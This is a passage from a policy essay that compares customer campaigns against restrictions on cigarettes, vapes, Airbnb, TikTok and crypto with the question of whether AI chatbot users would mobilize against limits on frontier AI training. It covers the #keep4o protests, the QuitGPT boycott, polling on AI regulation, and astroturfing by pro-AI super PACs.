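Australian grocers now have a more serious problem with illegal cigarettes. AAP's *Retailers ponder quitting ciggies as illegal sales soar* reported that the supermarket chain Ritchies had begun to phase out tobacco, and that IGA stores were lobbying for bigger fines on landlords who rent to illegal tobacconists. STOP's *Australian Lotteries and Newsagents Association (ALNA)* reports that the newsagents' association, whose corporate members include all three tobacco companies, blames plain packaging for the illegal trade. High prices are a more likely cause. A British American Tobacco manager told a British government review in 2014 that counterfeiting in Australia had "absolutely" fallen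 since plain packaging was introduced.

Retailers can also bargain with governments directly. San Francisco offered corner stores incentives to replace tobacco with fresh fruit and vegetables, and *Exposing tobacco companies' retail presence and highlighting regulatory options* reports that the city reached an agreement with the retailers' association.

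## Customers who did mobilize: vapers, Airbnb hosts, TikTok users and crypto owners

Few smokers would pay a pound or give up an evening to defend cigarettes, even when a cigarette company covered the rest of the cost. Customers may seldom fight for any product, or cigarettes may have been an exception. Vapers, Airbnb hosts, TikTok users and cryptocurrency owners have all been at the center of campaigns against restrictions on something they used, and many real people took part in each.

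### Vapers and the flavor ban of 2019

On September 11, 2019, President Trump announced plans to ban most flavored e-cigarettes because so many teenagers were using them. Adult vapers reacted almost at once. The main American vapers' group, the Consumer Advocates for Smoke-Free Alternatives Association (CASAA), began a campaign of calls and emails to the White House. YouTubers who covered vaping sent their followers to Twitter, where they spread the slogan "We Vape, We Vote".

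Many of the people who mobilized to defend vaping had quit smoking by switching to vapes and believed vaping had saved their lives. Others sold vapes for a living. KFF Health News' *‘We Vape, We Vote’* reported more than 10 million adult vapers and 20,000 vape shop owners. One owner in Michigan, where the governor had temporarily banned most flavors, went to the emergency room with anxiety about the ban, which he had mistaken for a heart attack.

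The vapers needed little prompting. An officer of the Vapor Technology Association, the trade group for manufacturers and shops, said state and local groups were ahead of the national organization: "We haven't really had to move them because they're doing it already." The vapers also weren't working for Juul, then the dominant brand. Fortune (2019) reported that Juul had said it would stop lobbying on flavor limits, and Vice found that vapers who protested in Washington disdained the company for its marketing.

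On November 4, the night before officials planned to announce the ban, Trump refused to sign the memo approving it. KFF Health News' *Once Upon A Time Everything Seemed Ready To Go* (2019) carries the Washington Post's account, in which an adviser said Trump feared job losses. White House and campaign officials said he also worried about angry shop owners and their customers at the next election.

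In January 2020 the FDA adopted a narrower policy against flavored cartridges, the kind Juul sold, but spared menthol. Consultant360 reported that the agency expected little effect on vape shops, which mainly sold other products. Watts and colleagues recount that disposable vapes, which the policy largely left alone, then became very popular. The vapers had won a real victory, but it was fragile. Glantz (2020), in *FDA announces enforcement plan for some flavored e-cigs; local action remains key*, pointed out that the policy was only a non-binding statement of enforcement plans and that every e-cigarette on the market was still being sold illegally.

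A CASAA board member gave vapers and small businesses most of the credit for Trump's reversal. McDonald (2019), in *Trump Changes His Mind on Flavors; Future Remains in Doubt*, listed two months of calls, emails and Twitter posts, along with a rally in Washington. Hundreds of vapers attended the rally outside the White House on November 9, but it can't have caused the reversal, because Trump had changed his mind on November 4.

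McDonald also describes more conventional lobbying. The Vapor Technology Association ran television commercials and paid for a poll, by a firm that had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, in which 97 percent of vapers in battleground states strongly opposed a flavor ban. Paul Blair of Americans for Tax Reform, Grover Norquist's antitax group, told campaign officials that Trump could lose the election because of angry vapers, and that the parents he hoped to please were unlikely to vote on this one issue.

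The evidence that vapers could swing an election was weak. *GOP allies warn vaping ban will sink Trump in 2020* (Treene, 2019) compared the number of adult vapers in each battleground state with the winning margin in 2016, but that comparison matters only if many vapers would change their vote over flavors. Activists liked to cite Senator Ron Johnson's surprise reelection in Wisconsin in 2016, which Johnson thanked vapers for making possible. The operative behind the vapers' effort said his political action committee had raised just over $3,000 and distributed some 400,000 postcards. That is less than a cent per postcard, so either somebody else paid for the printing or the number is too high. The losing candidate's campaign manager saw no sign that vapers had decided the race.

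Trump had won several states narrowly, so keeping flavored vapes on sale looked like the safer choice even without proof.

### Independent vapers' groups and British American Tobacco's

Vapers were much more willing to call the White House than to pay for an organization. Filter's *Leading US Nicotine-Consumer Voice Falls Silent* (2025) reports that CASAA's 250,000 registered members donated a total of about $2,000 a month, or less than a cent each, while the group needed at least $10,000. Industry money had made up much of the difference, first from small vape businesses and, from 2016, also from tobacco companies.

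CASAA lost much of that support when it opposed bills to end sales of vapes that the FDA had not authorized. Tobacco companies with authorized products wanted those bills. CASAA (2025) told its members that unauthorized products still made up more than 90 percent of the market for safer nicotine products, so it was siding with its members against its largest funders. It ended its lobbying that August for lack of money. FOREST had also lost a sponsor by showing independence, but it survived because other tobacco companies kept funding it.

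Most vapers' groups abroad are tiny. *Global survey of consumer organizations advocating for safer nicotine products* (Jerzyński, Harding and Stimson, 2023) received responses from 52 of them. Former smokers who had switched to other nicotine products founded all 52. Together, the groups had 13 paid workers and $309,810 in funding, and 31 had received no funding.

None of the 52 groups reported money from tobacco companies. But these were self-reports to an agency that promotes these products and that many of the groups trusted. CASAA, which has openly said it took tobacco money, was probably among them, since the oldest group in the survey dated from 2009, the year CASAA was founded. If so, it may have reported none because the question covered only a short period. Even so, the survey makes it hard to believe that cigarette companies invented the vapers' movement.

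The tobacco industry did pay for part of the vapers' mobilization. The Consumer Choice Center, a lobby group with funding from British American Tobacco, launched the World Vapers' Alliance in May 2020. In 2021 the center paid $2.2 million to Red Flag, a lobbying firm that also worked for British American Tobacco, according to TobaccoTactics' *World Vapers' Alliance*. That was about seven times the combined funding of the 52 groups in the survey, although some of the money may have paid for other work.

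Sollenberger and Bredderman (2022) obtained emails and planning documents from the campaign for *Guess Who's Secretly Backing This 'Anti-Smoking' Vape Group*. A Red Flag employee told a subcontractor not to mention British American Tobacco when writing to the center. Under a plan for the Netherlands, staff would carry stationery in various sizes, colors and styles so supporters would write politicians "seemingly organic letters". Two people who had worked on the campaigns said British American Tobacco "ran the show".

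The Consumer Choice Center replied in *Response to recent media coverage of the CCC’s Harm Reduction work* that it had always disclosed its funding from British American Tobacco and that no donor directed its work. It blamed the story on disgruntled former subcontractors. The center did disclose the funding on its website, but a vaper who read the alliance's list of partners would not have found the company there.

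Committed vapers knew about the company's role in the alliance. The trade site Vaping360's *Astroturf Vaping Group Exposed (For the Second Time)* called it "the worst-kept secret in vaping" and a major reason why the alliance had only 20,000 individual members. The alliance has since claimed more than 50,000 without giving evidence. The European Union suspended the alliance from its lobbying register in 2024 and removed it in late 2025.

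American vapers got much of what they wanted in 2026, after CASAA had stopped lobbying. On May 5 the FDA (2026) authorized its first vapes in flavors other than tobacco and menthol. The same month it published guidelines that let companies sell some vapes and nicotine pouches before it had fully vetted them. Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice (2026) reported in *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* that the guidelines could bring hundreds more products to market. Some FDA enforcement officials first heard of the guidelines the night before publication.

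The companies were probably mostly responsible for the FDA guidelines. Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that the guidelines followed months of complaints from industry lobbyists close to the White House, and Tahir's *Trump Bought Tobacco Stocks and Raked In Industry Donations* (2026) describes large sums of tobacco money going to Trump's political movement. Vapers had also campaigned loudly in 2019, but by 2026 their main organization could not pay two salaries.

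### Airbnb and Proposition F

In November 2015 San Francisco voted on Proposition F, which would have limited short-term rentals of a home to 75 nights a year. Rents had soared, and supporters of the measure blamed Airbnb for taking apartments off the market. Airbnb and its hosts had a lot to lose in the company's home city. A one-bedroom apartment could bring in roughly $2,500 to $5,300 a month, according to The Billfold's *Airbnb Spends $8 Million to Defeat Proposition F* (2015).

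Two months before the vote on Proposition F, Airbnb hired Chris Lehane, a former Bill Clinton White House adviser, as its head of policy and public affairs (Fortune (2015)). The campaign against the measure reported 236,413 attempts to reach voters at their doors and 226,597 phone calls, in a city of fewer than 900,000 people. Airbnb spent more than $8 million, which was 96 percent of the money on its side, according to The Bold Italic.

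The measure lost by 111,348 votes to 88,945, according to Ballotpedia's *City of San Francisco Initiative to Restrict Short Term Rentals (November 2015)*. Airbnb spent at least $70 for each vote against it, about ten times what cigarette companies spent per vote on Proposition 188 in 1994. The tobacco campaign lost badly despite its spending, so money can't be the whole explanation. Airbnb had the easier task because it needed only a no vote, and voters who are unsure about a ballot measure tend to vote no. It also had more appealing advocates than any Philip Morris had found, such as neighbors who paid their mortgages by renting out a spare room.

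It is harder to say how much the hosts did on their own. Airbnb paid for the organizing, and the totals for doors knocked on and calls made do not separate volunteer hosts from paid canvassers. Lehane called home sharing "both a community and a movement". The day after the vote, he announced that Airbnb would help hosts set up clubs in 100 cities to campaign for home sharing.

Like RJ Reynolds's smokers' groups, Airbnb's host clubs had local members and a company that supplied organizers and training. But Airbnb acknowledged its role publicly, and hosts had a financial reason to attend city council meetings, since a vote against short-term rentals might cost them thousands of dollars a month.

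Airbnb hosts helped win an election in San Francisco, but the victory didn't last. In June 2016 the city's Board of Supervisors voted to fine rental websites that listed unregistered hosts. Airbnb sued, then settled in 2017 and agreed to help enforce registration. When the registration deadline arrived in January 2018, Airbnb's listings in the city fell by about half. Many hosts had never registered as the law required, so they were in a weak position to complain once the city began checking.

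### TikTok's call button

TikTok's campaign lasted only days. On March 7, 2024, a House committee voted on a bill to make ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, sell the app or lose access to American app stores. That day, TikTok showed many of its American users a message telling them to call Congress. One version, reproduced in the House China Select Committee's *Letter to TikTok* (2024), read, "Congress is planning a total ban of TikTok."

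The bill's author said he wanted a change of owner, not a ban. TikTok was exaggerating, but the bill did provide for a ban if ByteDance refused to sell.

The only button on the screen was "Call Now", and users who did not want to call had to quit the app and reopen it. Those who pressed the button typed in their zip code and got their representative's number. The House China Select Committee later collected these details in its *Letter to FTC re TikTok* (2024), along with a news report that thousands of children had called.

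The message prompted people to flood congressional offices with calls, and some offices shut off their phones, Fortune (2024) reported. The committee still approved the bill 50–0 that same day, and the full House passed it 352–65 on March 13. President Biden signed a version of it into law on April 24.

TikTok made its appeal openly, in its own app, rather than through a front group. Its users also had something to lose, and some made their living on the app. But the company had prompted every call that came through the button, and congressional staff could tell. Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails* quotes a report that some staff did not take the callers seriously because they seemed ill-informed, sounded like pranksters or were "teenagers and old people" who said they were on the app all day.

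Techdirt also argues that the calls backfired. Many members of Congress already feared that a Chinese company could use the app to sway Americans, and TikTok had just shown that it could get a huge number of them to act in an afternoon. The calls very likely hardened some members' views, but they probably did not change the result, because a bill that passed committee 50–0 already had plenty of support that morning.

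TikTok's users mattered more afterward, as an audience that Trump wanted to keep. The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, and TikTok briefly went dark in the United States that weekend. Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020, now said he had a warm spot for it because he thought it had helped him with young voters. Over the next year he repeatedly put off enforcing the law. In January 2026 ByteDance moved the American app into a joint venture in which it kept just under 20 percent. The app stayed available, as its users wanted, and Congress got most of the ownership change it had asked for.

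### Crypto owners and Fairshake's money

Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, launched the advocacy group Stand With Crypto in 2023. The company presented it as "a grassroots, organic bottom-up effort", according to Blockworks' *Coinbase launches nonprofit to advance crypto legislation*. The group graded politicians on their views of crypto and helped members contact them.

It had some real support. By the end of that October, 80,000 people had given it $2 million, according to CoinDesk's *Coinbase-Backed Advocacy Group Enlists Crypto Masses, Raises $2M From 80,000* (2023). Half the money came from Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong. The other donors gave an average of about $12 each, which is more than FOREST or CASAA could get from most of their supporters. But the group counted only about 16,000 calls and emails to Congress, or one for every five donors.

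By mid-2024 Stand With Crypto claimed a million members, who could join by filling in a short online form. When its political action committee had to report its donors, Molly White, a writer who tracks the crypto industry's political spending, found that the committee had taken in $13,690 from seven people over three months. Two worked for Stand With Crypto and two for Coinbase.

The group claimed on its homepage that "crypto advocates" had donated nearly $180 million. After White reported that the figure was false, the group added a note saying that $177.8 million of it had come from big crypto companies and their executives. White had found the same problem in an earlier version of the page, which claimed $87 million. The donations listed then totaled about $1.18 million, including $1 million from one company, MoonPay.

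Most of the companies' money went to Fairshake, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Coinbase gave it $45.5 million between November 2023 and May 2024. By the fall of 2024, Fairshake had spent over $132 million on congressional races, according to OpenSecrets figures reported by Unchained.

A source told Unchained that Stand With Crypto had no affiliation with the super PAC Fairshake. They were separate organizations, but Coinbase was the main backer of both, and Stand With Crypto had been counting Fairshake's donors as part of its community.

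Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million to help Bernie Moreno unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio, but its advertisements hardly mentioned crypto. This is good evidence that its strategists did not expect millions of crypto owners to vote on the issue. If they had, they would presumably have told those owners which candidate was on their side.

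In July 2025 Trump signed the first federal law on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, and the industry welcomed it. Stand With Crypto's part in this is almost impossible to isolate. In May 2024, for example, 71 House Democrats voted for a broader bill that the industry wanted. They had heard from Stand With Crypto's members by then, but they had also seen Fairshake spend millions against Porter two months earlier. By 2025 the president's family also owned a crypto business.

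Members of Congress had much more reason to fear the super PAC than letters from constituents who owned some Bitcoin, because $10 million in attack advertisements is much harder to ignore. The letters may have helped a little by giving members a respectable reason for a vote they already wanted to cast. Stand With Crypto's own organizers knew they had more to prove, and one told Punchbowl News that the 2026 midterms would be "where we prove that the crypto voter is a defining constituency".

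### Why these customers were easier to organize than smokers

Most American smokers wished they could quit. Vapers tended to believe vaping had let them quit smoking, and Airbnb hosts already liked the extra income. A campaign could ask vapers and hosts to defend something they were glad to have, whereas FOREST first had to tell smokers not to be embarrassed.

Having money at stake helped even more. Airbnb hosts earned rent, TikTok creators earned a living from their videos, and much of the vapers' campaign ran through vape shops whose owners faced ruin. Norquist called these shops the "megachurches" of the movement. Their owners resembled California's bar owners more than ordinary smokers, and they organized about as readily as the bar owners had. Without them, the 2019 campaign would have been much smaller.

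The threatened loss was also sudden and easy to understand. Smokers could still step outside to smoke after a ban, but vapers expected their flavors to disappear from shops within weeks, and TikTok users could picture the app vanishing from their phones. Crypto owners were the exception, because nobody was proposing to confiscate their coins and the dispute over which agency should regulate exchanges had little bearing on most of them. That may be why so few of them wrote to Congress even though so many had signed up.

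Technology companies could also reach their customers directly. RJ Reynolds needed cigarette coupons to find its smokers, and the National Smokers Alliance needed recruiters in bars. TikTok could show a message to much of its 170 million American users in a day, at almost no cost.

But officials learn less from a message that is easy to send. TikTok had the most direct channel of the four campaigns, yet the House passed the bill by more than five to one. The vapers had to find each other through shops, YouTube and Twitter, and some people took them for bots. *The Influence of Provaping "Gatewatchers"*, a study of Twitter posts about nicotine from the Covid period, found little evidence that they were. Vaping advocates ran 22 of the 25 most active accounts, and on average their accounts looked less automated than the others. A small number of advocates did much of the posting.

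All four cases are well known because customers mobilized, so they cannot show how often customers stay quiet when a product they like is threatened. Mobilizing also did not guarantee success. Vapers in 2019 faced one politician who was worried about his reelection and could stop the ban by not signing a memo, while TikTok's users faced a Congress in which both parties had already made up their minds.

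## Could the users of AI be mobilized against limits on frontier AI?

The vapers and Airbnb hosts who campaigned hardest were defending something they already had. Users of AI chatbots might do the same, and there are many of them. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet announced a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. If one in a thousand of OpenAI's weekly users wrote to a politician, politicians would receive 1.2 million letters.

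Some users are attached to chatbots in a way that few smokers were to a brand of cigarettes. In a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, about a quarter of American adults used chatbots daily. That is roughly 65 million people, compared with the 45 million smokers RJ Reynolds claimed to speak for in 1994. One in ten adults had used a chatbot for emotional support, and a smaller share for companionship. Such use is more common among young people. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion, 404 Media reported in November 2026.

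But cigarettes also had tens of millions of daily users, and hardly any of them joined FOREST. The best evidence of how AI users will respond when they lose something comes from a fight over one model.

### The fight to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed it for most users without warning. They protested at once. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could keep GPT-4o (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He also called the sudden removal of models that people depended on for work "a mistake", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

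There is no sign that any company organized this protest, and the only company with a commercial interest in GPT-4o was trying to retire it.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o during nine days that August. The posts came from only 381 accounts. About 27 percent of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users were angry that OpenAI had not given them a choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote.

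OpenAI tried again in 2026, announcing on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now had the warmth and creativity people had missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The protesters replied that most ChatGPT users were on the free plan and could not choose it. This was a fair objection to the percentage, but it did not count against the conclusion that few people were using the model. If ChatGPT had about 800 million users, as the protesters said, 0.1 percent would be 800,000 people.

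The second campaign was better organized. Supporters mailed handwritten letters to San Francisco, posted videos of themselves crying, collected more than 1,000 testimonials and threatened to all cancel their subscriptions on the day of the retirement. An online petition passed 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. Others tried to build substitutes, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026).

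OpenAI retired the model on schedule. In May the protesters proposed paying extra for a "legacy tier" with daily usage limits, and complained in *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (#Keep4o Community, 2026) that the company had never answered them. They were still campaigning in October, when OpenAI was about to shut off the earliest version of GPT-4o that software developers could use.

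*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives the best idea of the movement's size. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten posts each. The protesters cited the same collection in their May document, three months before Wu's paper appeared, so Wu was probably in touch with them. The number of accounts is small, less than 1 percent of 800,000, but it leaves out replies, other websites and people who never used the hashtag.

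These were a few thousand very determined people, more like the activists of FORCES than the people on the National Smokers Alliance's mailing list. They kept going for over a year without a sponsor. They won in August, when the removal had surprised everyone at once, but lost in February, by which time most users had moved to newer models.

### What the GPT-4o protesters wanted from government

Unlike smokers' rights groups, which asked governments to leave cigarettes alone, the GPT-4o protesters wanted governments to investigate OpenAI. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called on the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee to look into whether the company had deceived its subscribers. Supporters also prepared a survey of 645 users for the justice departments of California and Delaware. The respondents were mostly people who wanted the model back, so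 the survey is weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general.

In 46 percent of the posts with a specific demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 percent they wanted continued access to GPT-4o. These shares are approximate because Wu had an AI model sort the posts by demand and has not finished checking its accuracy.

The protesters did object to one kind of safety measure. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that it was switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had picked. About a fifth of the posts that made a demand opposed this or similar interference with the model's behavior. A law requiring chatbots to be more cautious with distressed users could therefore provoke them much more than a law about training new models.

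### QuitGPT

Another group of users organized against OpenAI itself. The QuitGPT campaign asked people to stop using ChatGPT, cancel their subscriptions and spread the word. Futurism reported 700,000 supporters in February 2026. The organizers objected mainly on political grounds, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a super PAC supporting President Trump, and the immigration agency ICE was using a recruitment tool powered by ChatGPT.

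The boycott grew in late February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Defense Department after its rival Anthropic fell out with the department over limits on military use. On February 28, U.S. uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent in a day, according to Sensor Tower data in The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*. Anthropic's Claude became the most popular free app in the United States that weekend, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

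QuitGPT soon claimed that more than 2.5 million people had taken part. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the count included anyone who had pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had quit, OpenAI would have lost fewer than three in every thousand of its 900 million weekly users at the time. The street protest was much smaller, and Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a "small throng" outside OpenAI's headquarters. By September OpenAI had gained another 300 million weekly users.

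The boycott therefore did little to slow ChatGPT's growth, but it showed how weakly users are tied to OpenAI. Many of the people who left probably went straight to Claude, a switch that takes only minutes. Such easy switching is a problem for a company that hopes its customers will defend it before Congress.

QuitGPT's organizers later turned to elections. According to QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, more than 50 organizations have joined their call for politicians to refuse money from the super PAC Leading the Future. Senator Ed Markey is among the politicians who have pledged to do so. In September the AI critic Gary Marcus called for a wider boycott over the dangers of the technology itself. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus 2026), he accused the leading companies of taking irreversible risks without the public's consent.

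### What users say about regulation

The people who posted about GPT-4o or joined QuitGPT were unusual, so polls give a better idea of what ordinary users think. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 American adults in June and July whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI, and separated the answers by how much people used AI.

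| AI use in the past month | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| Once, twice or a few times | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| Many times or almost every day | 63% | 29% | 6% |

Heavy users were more satisfied with things as they were, but nearly two thirds of them still wanted more regulation. They were also only about half as likely as non-users to say there was too much regulation. The groups are small, and that difference could shrink in a larger survey. The spring survey also found a difference, with 5 percent of heavy users and 14 percent of non-users saying there was too much, but the two surveys interviewed mostly the same people.

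Heavy use does not seem to produce much loyalty to the industry either. Among heavy users, 60 percent opposed new data centers in their area, and as many expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years as expected it to help. Adults under 30 were the age group most likely to want more regulation, at 74 percent. If they are as fond of AI companions as the young people in Gallup's survey, that fondness has not led them to side with the industry.

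Other polls had similar results. Navigator Research found that 60 percent of Americans wanted more regulation, including majorities of both users and non-users. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* describes a poll in which 53 percent of voters used an AI tool at least weekly, and 81 percent considered it important or essential for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs.

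These results look a lot like the Italian survey in which 72 percent of smokers wanted more regulation of smoking in public. Smokers elsewhere had similar views and often came to like a ban once they had lived with it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* found that the share of French smokers who called the ban on smoking in public places a good thing rose from 59 percent beforehand to 88 percent afterward.

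The comparison is imperfect because the Italian smokers were endorsing limits on their own behavior. An AI user who says the government has done "too little" may be thinking of privacy, children or jobs, and may never have considered a limit on training stronger models. The polls are good evidence that most users would not object to regulation on principle, but weaker evidence that they would accept a particular rule once they had to give something up.

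Most people also don't care much about AI yet. Navigator found that few considered it a top issue. Voters who rarely think about AI are equally unlikely to demand limits or to march against them.

### What AI's backers have done in the public's name

Leading the Future, the largest pro-AI super PAC, launched in August 2025 with $100 million. Its backers included Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, said a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and that they would be the "counterforce". They modeled the group on Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, where Vlasto also worked. By spring 2026, Leading the Future had raised or been promised more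 than $140 million.

Meta started its own super PACs and gave two of them a total of $65 million, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*.

Super PACs have to report their donors, so their part of the effort is well documented, but Build American AI, a nonprofit, does not have to report its donors. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy that created it* describes the group as Leading the Future's advocacy arm. In April 2026 a marketing agency working from the nonprofit's brief offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about AI and competition with China. The agency wanted people with left-leaning audiences, and viewers would not have learned who was paying. One sample script ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" WIRED broke the story, and *The Influence Machine*,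 an article critical of the industry, summarizes it.

That is astroturfing, and the evidence for it is good, because the offer came with a written brief.

The link between the super PAC Leading the Future and the news site Acutus is less certain. Tyler Johnston of the publication Model Republic found that the site had published 94 articles without naming an editor or owner. Detection software classified 69 percent of the articles as entirely machine-written. Such software makes mistakes, but the site's code also contained a button labeled "Generate Story Draft" and a tool that emailed interview questions under invented names. So AI almost certainly wrote much of the site. Johnston connected Acutus to Leading the Future through political consulting firms in the super PAC's network, which makes a link plausible but doesn't prove that the super PAC ordered or paid for the articles.

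The most serious charge has the least evidence. QuitGPT says that the super PAC Leading the Future "allegedly" ran an account on X called "Jonathan Doomer", which posed as an AI safety activist and called for political violence. QuitGPT is campaigning against Leading the Future, and its source for the claim is another group's post. Until someone produces evidence of who controlled the account, the claim should count only as an accusation.

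OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct Leading the Future. It also said that groups working on AI policy should not use "tactics like astroturfing".

The statement about the company's money may well be accurate, but it does not show how close the company is to the super PAC. According to *The Influence Machine*, Transformer reported that Chris Lehane, who ran Airbnb's campaign against Proposition F and now heads OpenAI's global affairs, had helped to shape the super PAC. OpenAI replied that he was not involved in its legal strategy, which leaves open whether he helped to shape the super PAC in other ways.

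These efforts have strikingly little to do with AI's users. The influencers were to talk about China and American jobs, not about a right to use chatbots. A Leading the Future affiliate spent more than $4.4 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety law, but its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir and linked him to deportations. As with Fairshake's silence about crypto, the choice of topics suggests that the strategists did not expect many voters to punish a candidate for regulating ChatGPT.

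### Present losses and future ones

The strategists may have noticed the main difference between AI and cigarettes. A smoking ban immediately takes away something smokers have, such as being able to smoke inside a bar. A limit on training stronger models leaves ChatGPT users with the same model they had the day before. They lose a model that does not exist yet, and they cannot know how much they would have liked it.

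People generally mind losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979. The GPT-4o protesters are an extreme example, because they did not want a stronger model. In May they proposed that OpenAI keep GPT-4o frozen, and they presented the lack of updates as "a feature".

The argument works well for a rule that only limits training. Other rules on frontier AI would come closer to what users already have.

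A government might require months of testing before a company releases a new model. Users would notice the delay mainly if the company had already promised them something. In October 2025 Altman promised an "adult mode" for ChatGPT by December. When it did not arrive, the GPT-4o protesters counted this as another betrayal, though a minor one compared with losing the model. A company could make delays more painful by announcing products early and then blaming the regulator.

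Withdrawing a model is the nearest thing to a smoking ban. If a regulator pulled a popular model overnight, it could expect at least the reaction OpenAI got in August 2025, and the company would have good reason to encourage the protest. But users are used to losing models. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, four months after its launch. Some users still complain, as in the 2026 petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent*, but most switch to whatever comes next. A regulator that gave notice and left an adequate replacement would probably face a small, angry protest that most users ignored.

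**Higher prices.** Heavy users watch their limits closely. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, got used to begging its head, Thibault Sottiaux, to reset their allowances. According to *赛博义父终于扛不住了* (梁, 2026), he promised them in October 2026 a visible improvement or a reset every day for 28 days, and granted resets on 14 of those days. The resets then stopped, and OpenAI changed how it measured usage.

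Those users could blame OpenAI or move to a rival. If a law raised every company's costs, the companies would blame the law, much as cigarette makers blamed taxes, the issue on which smokers' groups found most of their allies. But a limit on training might not raise prices. 梁 attributes OpenAI's new frugality partly to a shortage of computing power, and chips not used to train the next model can serve customers of the current one.

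**Restricted open weights.** A model's weights are the files needed to run it independently of its maker. A limit on releasing them could block something users have asked for. The GPT-4o protesters demanded the weights in February, and in October a supporter proposed that OpenAI release them as an archive, without the training data or methods, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). But in Wu's study, only 3.5 percent of the posts that made a demand asked for open weights or another form of long-term preservation. By late 2026 GPT-4o was also far behind the strongest models, so a rule aimed at frontier AI might not cover it.

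### The case that users would resist

One argument that users would resist limits is that AI companies can easily reach so many of them. Cigarette companies could write to millions of smokers, but letters cost postage and took days to arrive. An AI company can have hundreds of millions of users and show them a message the moment they open the app, as TikTok did. Many of them use AI for work they would struggle to do otherwise, and the company would need only a tiny fraction of its users to call Congress. By the time limits arrived, people would also depend on AI far more than they do now.

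A company could also make a future loss feel real by linking it to something people badly want. Medicine is the obvious choice. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 percent of Americans, and 72 percent of heavy users, expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, far more than for any other area. A patient with an incurable disease may care deeply about a model that does not exist yet. Citizens for a Sound Economy used the same idea in its "Death by Regulation" advertisements against the FDA.

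The best argument available to opponents of a training limit is that it would delay cures, and they may be right. If stronger models would find cures sooner, then delaying those models means that some people will die who would have lived. Whether a limit is still justified depends on how dangerous the stronger models would be, which patients have as much reason to worry about as anyone else.

### The case that they would not

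The counterargument is that when users have had chances to mobilize, they have mostly done so against the companies. Users angry about GPT-4o asked regulators to investigate OpenAI, and users who disliked the company's politics downloaded Claude. Most heavy users want more regulation, so a message in the app would have to change their minds before it could get them to call anyone. TikTok's users, by contrast, were asked to save an app that Congress was actually threatening to remove.

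Someone can use a product every day and still want limits on it, as most Italian smokers did. Cyrus Beschloss, the head of the company Verb, complained that people who oppose data centers, or AI altogether, use AI themselves, according to TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026). The charge of hypocrisy is weak for that reason, and weaker still against a limit on training, because supporting one does not require anybody to give up ChatGPT.

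I find this second case stronger as long as a law stays away from models already in use.

Users would then have little personal reason to oppose the limits, unless a company withdrew a popular model anyway and told them the law required it.

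## AI developers: startups, open-model builders and laboratory staff

Most ChatGPT users would notice little if a law limited the training of stronger models. The people who build AI have more at stake, but their worries differ. A startup may fear legal bills, while a programmer who builds on free models may fear that nobody will release the next one. Many employees of the leading laboratories own shares in companies that a limit would hold back, yet more than a thousand have asked the government to prepare for such a limit.

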